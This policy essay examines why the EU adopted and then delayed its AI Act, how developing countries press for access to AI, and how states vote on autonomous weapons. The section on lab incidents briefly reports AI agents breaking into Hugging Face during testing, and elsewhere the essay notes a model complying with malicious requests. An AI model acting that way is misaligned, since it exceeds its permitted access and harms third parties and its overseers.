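The European Union is the hardest case for the common claim that those behind in AI put catching up first. Its best developers trail both the American and the Chinese ones, yet in 2024 it adopted the AI Act, the first comprehensive AI law anywhere. In July 2026, it delayed the most demanding part of that law a few days before that part was due to apply. The claim fits the delay much better than the law's adoption, although Europe was behind both times.

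### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk, which depend mostly on how people use a system. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. *High-risk* uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, are legal but come with heavy obligations. Companies that offer chatbots or deepfake tools mainly have to tell people they are dealing with AI. The Act adds no new obligations for most other systems.

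Separate duties apply to developers of *general-purpose models*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They must document their models, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks, including the risk of losing control of a model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate the models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

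The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if they sell AI there or if people there use its output, according to *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, a guide by the law firm Cooley. The duties for the most powerful models therefore fall mainly on foreign companies, which include nearly all frontier developers.

### Why a region that is behind might regulate

A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the *Brussels effect*. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) gives the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as a well-known example, because it became the default for data privacy rules. This effect appeals to a region with a large market and few leading developers because the region can shape a technology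 it mostly buys from others.

Suppose a company earns $2 billion a year in Europe. Applying European rules to its only product would cost $300 million, and making a separate European version would cost $500 million, so the company applies the rules worldwide. If the rules also cost it $400 million in sales elsewhere, the total for a single product would rise to $700 million. The company would then make a separate European version, and the rules would protect only Europeans. If both options cost more than $2 billion, the company would leave Europe.

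Some European AI rules would spread abroad more easily than others. A company can limit notices about AI-generated content to European users, but training a separate model for Europe is expensive, so a safety test that European law requires may protect people elsewhere too. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) expected parts of the EU's AI Act to spread, both through companies' choices and through other governments copying the law.

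But a company can also release a model late in Europe, or not at all. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who study how governments and companies compete over AI rules, note that Meta and Apple have done this with some of their latest models, citing legal uncertainty.

The EU also had few frontier developers for the rules to hurt. Where it did have promising ones, governments were less keen on the rules. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation of the models behind general-purpose AI, while France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha hoped to compete with OpenAI. Lancieri and colleagues cite Mistral as a company that partly captured European regulators, drawing them away from the public interest and towards its own.

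Voters may also have influenced Europe's decision to regulate. Most Europeans will encounter AI as customers, employees or patients, not as owners of AI companies, so politicians have good reason to protect them. But the same is largely true of Americans, so voters' interests alone can't explain why Europe regulated first.

### Four ways the competition over rules could end

Lancieri and colleagues treat AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate. If it does, each company either complies or looks for a way around the rules. The government then responds to any evasion by stepping up enforcement or tolerating it. A company that finds the rules too burdensome can leave, as Google and Meta left China rather than accept its censorship.

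Governments also play against one another, because each wants AI companies and investment. Lancieri and colleagues see four possible international outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Countries keep their own rules and tolerate some evasion | Stricter consumer protection in the EU than in the United States |
| International harmonisation | Governments align their rules because the differences have become too costly | Reviews of company mergers |
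| Unilateral imposition | One large market's rules spread, through the Brussels effect | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers |
| Global fragmentation | Countries insist on their own systems, and companies build separate products or leave | China's controls on training data and foreign AI |

The EU would gain most from the Brussels effect, since it would get the rules it wants without negotiating them. Lancieri and colleagues considered both that outcome and global harmonisation unlikely in the near future, because governments see AI as a matter of security and industrial policy. They expected fragmentation, with some cooperation within groups of friendly countries. The full article, *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), describes a choice between two risks. If rules differ only a little, companies can exploit the gaps, but if countries close themselves off to prevent that, everyone loses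 the savings of a single large market.

The model doesn't quantify these costs, so it can't be used to work out how large a market must be for the Brussels effect to work. It does offer a possible reason why a state that is behind in AI might loosen its rules even if its rank and its view of the dangers stay the same. When President Trump repealed Biden's AI order in January 2025, companies gained a more permissive place to go, and the EU risked losing more business by keeping its rules strict.

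### The Draghi report and the delay

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness in September 2024, a month after the AI Act entered into force. It describes Europe as having fallen behind in the technologies likely to drive growth. According to ANSA (2024), the report found that 73% of foundation models since 2017 came from the United States, and that American companies received 61% of the funding for the main AI start-ups. Draghi also found that European productivity would be slightly better than American productivity if the American high-tech sector were excluded.

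Draghi thought Europe had probably lost the cloud computing market but still had a chance in AI, Kroet (2024) reports in *With AI, EU has opportunity to capitalise on digital, says Draghi*. If it missed that chance, Europe might end up "completely dependent on AI models developed abroad", according to heise online's *Draghi competition report*.

The EU's position looked no better a year later, when Draghi said that the United States had produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, China 15 and the EU three (Particle.news, *Draghi Warns EU Is Falling Further Behind*). He now called the AI Act "a source of uncertainty" (Kroet and Genovese, 2025).

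In a speech quoted in Sifted's *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act*, Draghi said that the Act's first rules had "landed without major complications" and asked for a pause only in the high-risk stage. Dozens of European start-ups and investors had asked for a pause that June, and 45 business leaders did the same in July.

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. The European Parliament adopted its own version in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). In June it approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*). Support fell between the two votes, but abstentions rose much more than votes against. The new law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

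| Duty | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
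| The Commission's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | No change |

The EU also made some permanent changes. Machinery makers will mostly follow separate machinery rules instead of the Act's high-risk duties, and mid-sized companies get exemptions that only smaller ones had before. The law also became stricter in one respect, with a ban from December 2026 on systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

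### Late standards, lobbying and American pressure

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready on time. Without standards, companies would have had to prove they met requirements nobody had yet spelled out.

Other officials spoke about competition. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the European Parliament who helped steer the law through, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" so that Europe could become an AI continent. When national governments approved the law, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs called it a step "towards a more competitive European Union", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

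Both reasons are believable. Late standards can justify a delay but not permanent relief for mid-sized companies. The preamble defends that relief by citing the companies' growth and innovation.

Digital-rights groups saw the official reasons as a pretext. European Digital Rights and more than 100 other organisations attacked the wider digital package in November 2025 as an attempt to dismantle protections in the name of simplification. Critics blamed lobbying by large technology companies and pressure from Washington. President Trump had certainly applied pressure in August 2025, when he threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies.

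Lobbying by European companies explains the delay better than American pressure does. European companies publicly asked for a pause months before the Commission proposed one, and the delay helped companies that use AI or build it into products, many of them European. American companies also gained, because they sell high-risk systems too. But the duties for general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American companies, kept their original dates. If Washington had dictated the changes, the rules for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have been the obvious place to start.

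Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the Act overregulates and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the EU only bought itself time. So far that is more accurate than "surrender", because the high-risk duties still have fixed dates, but a second postponement would make "surrender" more convincing.

The AI changes were also part of a much broader effort to simplify EU law. Since February 2025 the Commission has proposed ten simplification packages, in areas including farming, chemicals and cars. So the EU might well have loosened some AI rules even without ambitions in AI.

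### Does the retreat confirm the common claim?

The delay gives the claim some support, because the EU was behind and loosened its rules partly to catch up, as its officials said. But being behind can't explain both the Act and the delay. A laggard's preferences may depend on whether it still hopes to compete. If European leaders had given up on competing in AI, as Draghi nearly did on cloud computing, they would have had little to lose from strict rules.

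But European governments already hoped to compete when they passed the Act, as the French, German and Italian resistance in 2023 shows. Hope of reaching the frontier also can't explain why the EU left the duties on general-purpose AI models unchanged, since a European frontier developer would have to meet them too.

The EU's choice of which rules to relax makes more sense if Europe mainly hopes to do well at using AI. The Commission has had a special envoy for industrial AI since June 2026 and is preparing an industrial strategy, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The high-risk duties fall on the manufacturers, banks and hospitals that would have to put AI to use. So the EU relaxed the rules that would burden its own companies and kept those that would mostly burden foreign ones. This explanation is narrower than the common claim, and it can be tested. If Mistral or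 another European company reached the frontier, we would expect European governments to start asking for lighter duties on general-purpose models.

Japan and South Korea are also behind in AI and have AI laws, but much lighter ones. Japan's law, passed in May 2025, mainly promotes research and use. Companies are asked to cooperate with the government but face no fines under the law. South Korea's law, which took effect in January 2026, is closer to the European one, with duties for "high-impact" systems and labels for AI-generated content. But its maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised at least a year's grace before imposing any. GIGA placed both countries in the same cautious group as France and Germany, so caution about AI doesn't necessarily lead to strict law. Market size may be part of the reason, because neither country can count on foreign companies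 accepting costly rules in order to stay.

### What a large market can't reach

European rules apply to products on the European market, but a model can do harm before it reaches any market. The AI Act generally exempts testing before release, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such attacks, and that it is unclear whether the Act covers them. By late November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

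The threat of losing European customers has little effect on models that a company keeps in its laboratory. An international agreement could cover the development of models as well as their sale, and the EU has kept asking for one while loosening its own rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, pledged in the autumn to pursue a deal despite American resistance. The EU also backed a Finnish and Norwegian plan, which 20 more countries have signed, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The EU renewed its efforts in November, after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress.

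In late September, however, the Commission had still not decided whether to adopt stricter rules of its own, because doing so might harm the EU if other countries did not follow. EU officials therefore seem much more willing to accept a rule that binds everyone than one that binds Europe alone. A leading state could reason the same way, but it would also have to consider the risk to its lead, and the EU has no lead at the frontier.

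## India and developing countries: access to AI before limits on it

The EU can impose AI rules on foreign companies because they want European customers. Most developing countries have neither a market as large as the EU's nor a company near the frontier. Their governments often say development should come first, but few expect to catch up with OpenAI or DeepSeek. They mostly want to use AI, adapt it to local needs and have some say over it.

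### What "development first" means

The Group of 77 (2026), a coalition of developing countries at the United Nations, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" in a joint statement with China in July. Cai and Guan (2026) write in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, that many of these countries care less about catastrophic risks from frontier models than about crop warnings, public health, schooling and digital identity.

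Those uses all need computing power, which is scarce in poor countries. Africa has about 260 data centres, compared with 4,438 in the United States. These counts are crude because they treat a small building the same as a huge one. They put Germany, with about 500, ahead of China, with about 369, although China has far more AI computing power. Private investment in AI is a better measure. It came to $344.7 billion in 2025, with $285.9 billion in the United States, $12.4 billion in China and $5.9 billion in Britain. That left about $40 billion for all other countries, including rich ones.

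Many people can't use AI because they aren't online. About 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with about 27% in low-income countries. El Salvador ran into this problem after giving students more than 1.2 million laptops and tablets. In a Geneva session transcribed in the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026), Vice President Félix Ulloa said that students in mountainous areas who couldn't connect had played solitaire on the devices.

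Language is another barrier to access. Policy Circle's *AI Impact Summit 2026 puts deployment ahead of slogans* describes India's argument that AI will matter politically only if it reaches beyond English-speaking city dwellers. Reaching more people requires speech and text data in local languages, which foreign companies may have little commercial reason to collect.

Open-weight models spare a country the cost of training its own, but it still needs chips and engineers to run them. Developers rarely publish their training data, so users who can adapt a model still cannot fully audit it. Some licences also restrict use, though Meta's limit on products with more than 700 million monthly users would affect few companies in poor countries.

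Developing countries also want a role in making the rules. Cai and Guan point out that these countries have the most influence in the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions on AI are not binding. They have much less influence in technical standards bodies and export-control groups, whose decisions determine what they can buy and sell.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The focus of the international AI summits has shifted from safety toward development. At Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", as the Atlantic Council recounts. Bhatt (2026) traces the later changes in *From Safety to Impact*. The Seoul summit in 2024 produced a network of safety institutes and voluntary promises from companies. Paris added sustainability and access to infrastructure in 2025, and by February 2026, in New Delhi, the main subject was spreading AI and using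 it for development.

In a speech in Paris, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said he wanted AI's benefits to reach places where "capacities are most lacking", whether in computing power, talent, data or money, according to *The AI Race* (Uribe Terán, 2025). He also called for common standards to address risks, so he was asking for both access and safety.

The India AI Impact Summit had 600,000 participants, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris, according to Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*. A second Brookings article, *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, calls the India summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

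In the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), governments recognised the importance of making AI resources more affordable. They took note of a charter for spreading access to AI and an online collection of successful uses that other countries could copy, and welcomed a "Trusted AI Commons" of testing tools and benchmarks. All of these are voluntary. The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit raises India's profile in global AI landscape* (2026) notes that it also omits "inclusivity", and that a proposed "AI Safety Commons" had been renamed.

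By 24 February, 91 countries and international organisations had endorsed the declaration, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). They included China, Russia and the EU, as well as the United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign in Paris. The United States signed despite the Trump administration's opposition to international texts on AI, but the declaration required nothing of American companies and avoided some of the language that the United States had reportedly disliked in Paris.

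Support from developing countries was less complete than the total implies. The list of endorsers on an Indian embassy's website includes only 12 African countries and omits Nigeria and South Africa. In GIGA's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the researcher Sangeeta Mahapatra criticizes the summit for not addressing potential job losses or rising electricity demand.

### Why India chose guidelines over a law

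India had already decided against a general AI law. The guidelines it published in November 2025 rely on existing laws and sector regulators, according to the law firm JSA's summary, *India Artificial Intelligence Governance Guidelines*. EY's *AI governance guidelines* contrasts this approach with the EU's and with earlier Indian advisories that had seemed more prescriptive. The Indian government concluded only that a new law was unnecessary at this stage, so it could still change its mind.

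Relying on guidelines and existing regulators makes sense for a country that wants to build an AI industry but doesn't yet know which rules it will need. A government can revise guidelines faster than a law, and regulators who know banking or medicine can deal with AI in their own fields. But a general-purpose model may not clearly fall within any regulator's field.

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) treat safety mainly as a condition for adoption, warning that people may not use AI if they don't trust it. India has an AI Safety Institute to do research, draft standards and test systems. A government can want public trust in AI and an institute like this without fearing that a frontier model will escape human control.

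India is also more ambitious than most developing countries. The government approved ₹104 billion for its IndiaAI Mission in 2024, and ISAS (2026) reports that the government plans to add about 20,000 graphics processors, the main chips for AI, to a national pool of 38,000. In September 2026 the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the United Nations that each nation had a right to shape its AI ecosystem by developing its own models. A ceiling on training at today's frontier would probably leave India plenty of room to do so, but restrictions on buying chips could hurt it much sooner.

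### What developing countries asked the UN for

The United States and China both sought credit for helping poorer countries with AI. The US-sponsored resolution of March 2024 linked AI to sustainable development. A second resolution, which China promoted and the General Assembly passed that July, covered *capacity building*, meaning help with the skills, institutions and infrastructure a country needs to use and govern AI. Neither resolution required anyone to provide that help.

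In August 2025, the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create the scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The United States later voted against the panel's members. The panel assesses AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and governments discuss its findings at the Dialogue. The panel published a preliminary report in time for the first Dialogue in July 2026.

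Both sides of the debate have used that report. UN Geneva's *AI Governance* quotes the panel's warning of "catastrophic harm", whether from AI itself or from people who misuse it. The Group of 77 instead emphasised the report's findings that few countries have the computing power, data and expertise to develop AI.

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It ended with a summary by its chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, and was not a negotiation. The Group of 77 asked for permanent, voluntarily funded help with capacity building, better coordination among UN bodies, and for the Dialogue to arrange practical cooperation. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, went further in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), asking for mandatory technology transfer, a Global Fund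 on AI, and national control over training data. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also pressed for a fund.

The countries making these requests had little to offer in return. The countries that negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty could trade away the option of building a bomb, but a country that can't train a frontier model gives up nothing by promising not to train one. Their best leverage may be raw materials. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that ministers from the Democratic Republic of Congo and South Africa linked AI to their countries' minerals at the United Nations in September. In Geneva, the Group of 77 appealed more to fairness and shared benefit.

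### Would strict rules keep late developers dependent?

Many of these governments worry that rules made elsewhere will be too expensive for their companies. A country that wants access to the European market, or European development money, has reason to copy European rules. Cai and Guan warn that it may then face compliance costs before it has much of an AI industry. If local companies can't afford those costs, the country will keep buying from foreign ones. Much of the world already depends heavily on foreign AI. The Third World Network cites a RAND estimate that American models received about 93% of global visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025. That figure leaves out models people run on their own computers, so it probably understates the use of Chinese open-weight models.

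Suppose a Kenyan company with $500,000 in annual revenue wants to sell a medical AI tool in three markets, each with its own $50,000 safety test. Testing would take 30% of that revenue, or 10% if all three regulators accepted the same test. Such savings are the case for *interoperability*, which means making countries' rules compatible without making them identical. Costa Rica proposed in Geneva that governments agree on a minimum version by 2027, with shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026).

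The argument about costs is strong against rules on ordinary AI products but much weaker against limits on frontier training. A cap on only the largest training runs would not directly burden a Kenyan medical company. The company could still lose out if a treaty restricted chips or open-weight models, or if the leading companies slowed down and released better models later.

In September, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his country took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". This is roughly the position one would expect from a state far behind in AI, since a freeze might make it safer but could also shut it out. Developing countries made a similar complaint about nuclear exporters in the 1970s. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, was more hostile than Dar, saying, "We refuse to surrender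 our technological future to paranoia."

How much a delay would hurt poor countries depends on what AI can do for them, and estimates vary widely. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (Dunya News, 2026) reports that the IMF thinks AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years. The World Bank has said AI could bring developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they fix gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills.

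If the IMF's estimate is right and the gains arrive evenly, a one-year delay would leave the region's economy about 0.4% smaller than it would otherwise be. A government could reasonably accept that loss if it thought the delay would cut the risk of a ruinous disaster by one percentage point. The loss would be far larger under the World Bank's estimate. But under either estimate, much of the gain could come from existing models, which would remain available if frontier development slowed.

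### Exposure to harm

Developing countries also have reasons to want stricter rules. Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme told the Geneva session that AI was entering countries through vendors and government purchasing too fast for institutions to keep up. A government without technical staff may be unable to test what it buys. El Salvador, for example, gives every public school student a free AI tutor from Elon Musk's xAI, according to Ulloa. If the tutor gave harmful advice, the government would have to rely largely on a foreign company to fix it.

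A country's choice of models can add to the danger. Chatham House says many countries must choose between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. The Chinese models are cheaper to adapt and reduce dependence on a single supplier, but the DeepSeek model that CAISI tested complied with far more malicious requests than its American counterparts. A country that can't afford its own safety testing benefits most from a requirement that developers test their models.

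It is harder to show that AI harms these countries more than rich ones. The South Centre says that AI has unequal effects on their workers and economies, but its statement gives no figures. People with little internet access may be less exposed for now to some harms, such as deepfakes. The argument that these countries are more exposed therefore rests mainly on their weak institutions, not on a count of victims. If AI models caused a global disaster, poor countries would suffer alongside rich ones despite having had no say over those models.

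Some developing countries already regulate AI or parts of it. Ulloa listed four Salvadoran laws, covering AI promotion, data protection, cybersecurity and robotics. The AI promotion law also helps to govern the technology, because it created a national AI agency. Some Latin American countries borrow from the EU's system of risk levels, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has a voluntary guide. These measures show that countries far behind in AI can still regulate it, though laws that mostly promote AI are weak evidence of a willingness to limit it.

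Some governments also want binding international rules. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called in September for a UN convention on AI. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Neither country has a frontier AI project that it would have to stop under such rules.

### Why they do not act as one bloc

Cai and Guan divide developing countries into four groups by their capabilities and what their governments want from AI. The groups include a few wealthy states, such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, because of their role in regional rules or position in the AI industry.

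| Group | Examples | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Nigeria, Kenya, Senegal | Use AI for growth and public services |
| Rule-balancing | Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia | Stay flexible between American, European and Chinese rules |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, United Arab Emirates | Build their own capacity and influence global rules |
| External-embedding | Pacific and Caribbean island states | Adopt rules from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies |

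These countries agree that access is too unequal, but they want different remedies. India can use a summit to promote its own industry and its influence over standards. A poorer country may care more about reliable electricity and someone to pay for a data centre. Acting together also takes money and expert staff, which the countries that most need allies are least able to provide. Cai and Guan therefore expect loose coalitions on particular issues, such as affordable computing power or data in local languages, but not a lasting bloc that could rival the United States and China.

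The September speeches support the conclusion better than they support the four groups. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI in advance, while Erdoğan asked for a global convention. But Barbados, which is in the group that supposedly adopts rules written by others, was among the clearest in demanding a role in writing them. Cai and Guan also sort countries partly by their governments' stated aims, so the groups can't fully explain those aims.

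When these countries are divided, larger powers can more easily deal with them one at a time. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) expects African states to keep negotiating individually with the main regulatory powers unless they agree to treat the African Union's AI strategy as a common starting point. It also warns them against selective incentives that would break up a shared position. An offer of cheap computing power from the United States or China could be such an incentive, even though it would give an African government much of what it asked for in Geneva.

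## Autonomous weapons: where states without the technology want binding rules

Many of the developing countries that asked the United Nations for access to AI have also asked it for a binding treaty restricting autonomous weapons. The UN defines these as weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

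The pilot of a remote-controlled drone picks each target. With an autonomous drone, a soldier might supply only an area to search and a description, such as a type of vehicle, and the drone would attack whatever its sensors matched to that description. Navies have long had guns that shoot down incoming missiles this way, but only near the ship and for a short time. AI makes it practical to use such weapons over larger areas, for longer, and against people.

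### A treaty or voluntary principles

Most supporters of a treaty want it to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons only if people kept meaningful control over them. The United States prefers voluntary principles, and Russia argues that the existing laws of war are enough.

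The laws of war already require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon they use. But treaty supporters argue that these laws were not written with automated targeting in mind. If a drone mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier six hours after launch, it may be hard to say who broke the law, because the commander didn't choose the bus and the programmer may never have heard of the operation.

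A stronger objection to a treaty is that cheating would be easy. A software update could make a piloted drone autonomous without changing how it looks, so inspectors would see little evidence of a violation. A government that expected to obey a ban while its rivals ignored it would have a good reason to refuse, whether it led or lagged in AI.

### How states voted at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, each time on a proposal from Austria. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, published the 2023 votes, and its *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists those for 2024. The 2025 figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

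| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For – against – abstaining | 152 – 4 – 11 | 166 – 3 – 15 | 164 – 6 – 7 |
| United States | For | For | Against |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
| India | Against | Abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| Austria | For | For | For |

Support has barely changed. In the Assembly's disarmament committee, which votes first, 164 states backed the text in 2023, 156 in 2025 and 163 in 2026. The 2026 count comes from *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups.

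A vote in favour commits a government to very little, because none of these resolutions opened treaty negotiations. In 2023 the General Assembly asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and in 2024 it arranged informal consultations in New York. In November 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Dozens of governments therefore vote for the resolutions without backing a treaty.

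The United States' position in AI does not easily explain its votes. In 2024 it voted for a resolution that created a new forum, after vigorously opposing a mandate for treaty talks. In 2025 it voted against a milder text. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) criticizes that text for merely encouraging "further exchanges" and otherwise supporting the existing talks in Geneva. The United States led in AI at the time of both votes, but it had changed presidents between them, as it had when it turned against non-binding texts on AI safety.

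In 2025 the United States also opposed a resolution that did little more than arrange informal discussions of military AI in Geneva. The resolution passed 167 to five. China neither opposed it nor abstained.

Governments sometimes vote against a resolution even when they accept the idea in it. In 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control over the command systems for nuclear weapons, by 118 votes to nine with 44 abstentions. Britain, France and the United States voted against, although all three had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

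### The military AI summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on the responsible military use of AI. These summits cover much more than autonomous weapons, including intelligence analysis and planning, and their declarations are voluntary. If the leader objected only to binding rules, it should have been willing to sign these declarations.

| Summit | Document | Endorsed by | United States | China |
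|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60 countries | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Statement of principles | 35 of the 85 countries attending | No | No |

Russia and India endorsed none of the three, and Israel attended the summit in The Hague without signing. Britain, France, Germany and South Korea signed in A Coruña even though the United States did not, so American allies don't simply copy Washington. Ukraine, which was fighting a war largely with drones, also signed.

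China signed the first and vaguest document and declined the more practical one that followed. Its position in the Geneva talks is equally ambiguous. Since 2018 it has called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 paper for the talks, it defined unacceptable weapons very narrowly. Among other things, a weapon would have to be impossible to stop once it was running and kill indiscriminately. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban based on this definition and keep almost everything it is building.

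### Rank, alliance or exposure?

The 2024 vote is the most useful for comparing explanations because the largest number of states withheld their support, with three opposing the resolution and 15 abstaining. The table below sorts them roughly, though Iran and Türkiye could each fit in more than one row.

| Likely reason | States |
|---|---|
| Investing heavily in autonomous weapons | Russia, China, India, Israel, Iran, Türkiye |
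| Close to Russia politically | Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria |
| At war with Russia or afraid of being next | Ukraine, Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania |
| No obvious reason | Fiji, Saudi Arabia |

A state's rank in frontier AI is a poor predictor of whether it wants binding rules on autonomous weapons. Russia is far behind China in frontier AI and has opposed every one of these resolutions. India, Iran and Türkiye are also far from the frontier. A country can be far behind in frontier AI and still be a serious producer of autonomous weapons, because a useful attack drone doesn't need the best language model.

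A state's rank in the weapons industry is a better predictor of its vote, but it does not explain why the United States voted yes in 2024, or why South Korea and France, which also make advanced weapons, neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. Rank is more useful for predicting a state's position on a treaty. Human Rights Watch names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the states that have repeatedly blocked treaty negotiations in Geneva, and all four build these weapons.

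Some states vote with Russia because they are its allies. Belarus has done so every time, and Mali, whose military government relied on Russian fighters, did so in 2023. The United States has much less influence. When it switched to voting against the resolution in 2025, the only other states to vote no were Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Poland and Türkiye were the only NATO members to abstain. Belgium, also a NATO member, led the push for a binding treaty in November 2026 with Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

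Exposure to attack can make a state more or less willing to ban autonomous weapons. Six of the abstentions in 2024 came from Ukraine and countries on or near NATO's border with Russia, which are among the most likely to face these weapons. They have good military reasons to abstain. Russia has more soldiers than any of them, and drones are a cheap way to make up the difference. Autonomy also helps when an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that drones caused most of that year's casualties in Ukraine.

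Other countries exposed to attack want a treaty. Azerbaijan used Israeli-made attack drones very effectively against Armenia in 2020, and Armenia co-sponsored the 2025 resolution. So did Moldova, which borders Ukraine and has at least as much reason to fear Russia as Romania does. But Moldova is neutral and has a tiny army, while Romania belongs to NATO and can expect access to its allies' weapons. The threat of attack seems to make governments favour a ban if they expect only to face these weapons, but hesitate if they also expect to field them.

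This fits the list of co-sponsors in 2025, mostly countries with little prospect of building such weapons, including Barbados, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka and Vanuatu. In February 2023, more than 30 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean had already called for urgent negotiations on a treaty. They have reason to fear these weapons. In Sudan, drone attacks reportedly killed at least 19 people, ten of them children, over a single weekend in 2026. Those drones may well have had pilots, but the attacks show that advanced weapons can spread quickly to wars in poor countries. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, warned in November that autonomous weapons could soon become widely accessible too.

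However, it is hard to tell whether states support a ban because they fear these weapons or because they have little to lose. Panama, Kiribati and Liechtenstein have no armies, so they would give up nothing under a ban and might support one even if they thought an attack very unlikely. But having little to lose can't explain why some governments do much more than vote. Austria has spent years organising support for these resolutions, and Belgium and Brazil have arms industries that a treaty could restrict.

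The votes from NATO's eastern border also changed quickly. None of the six opposed the 2023 resolution or abstained on it, and by 2025 only Poland was still abstaining. The danger from Russia remained, so the wording of each text probably mattered. The 2024 resolution moved part of the discussion to New York, where no single country could block it, while the 2025 resolution left the discussion mainly to Geneva.

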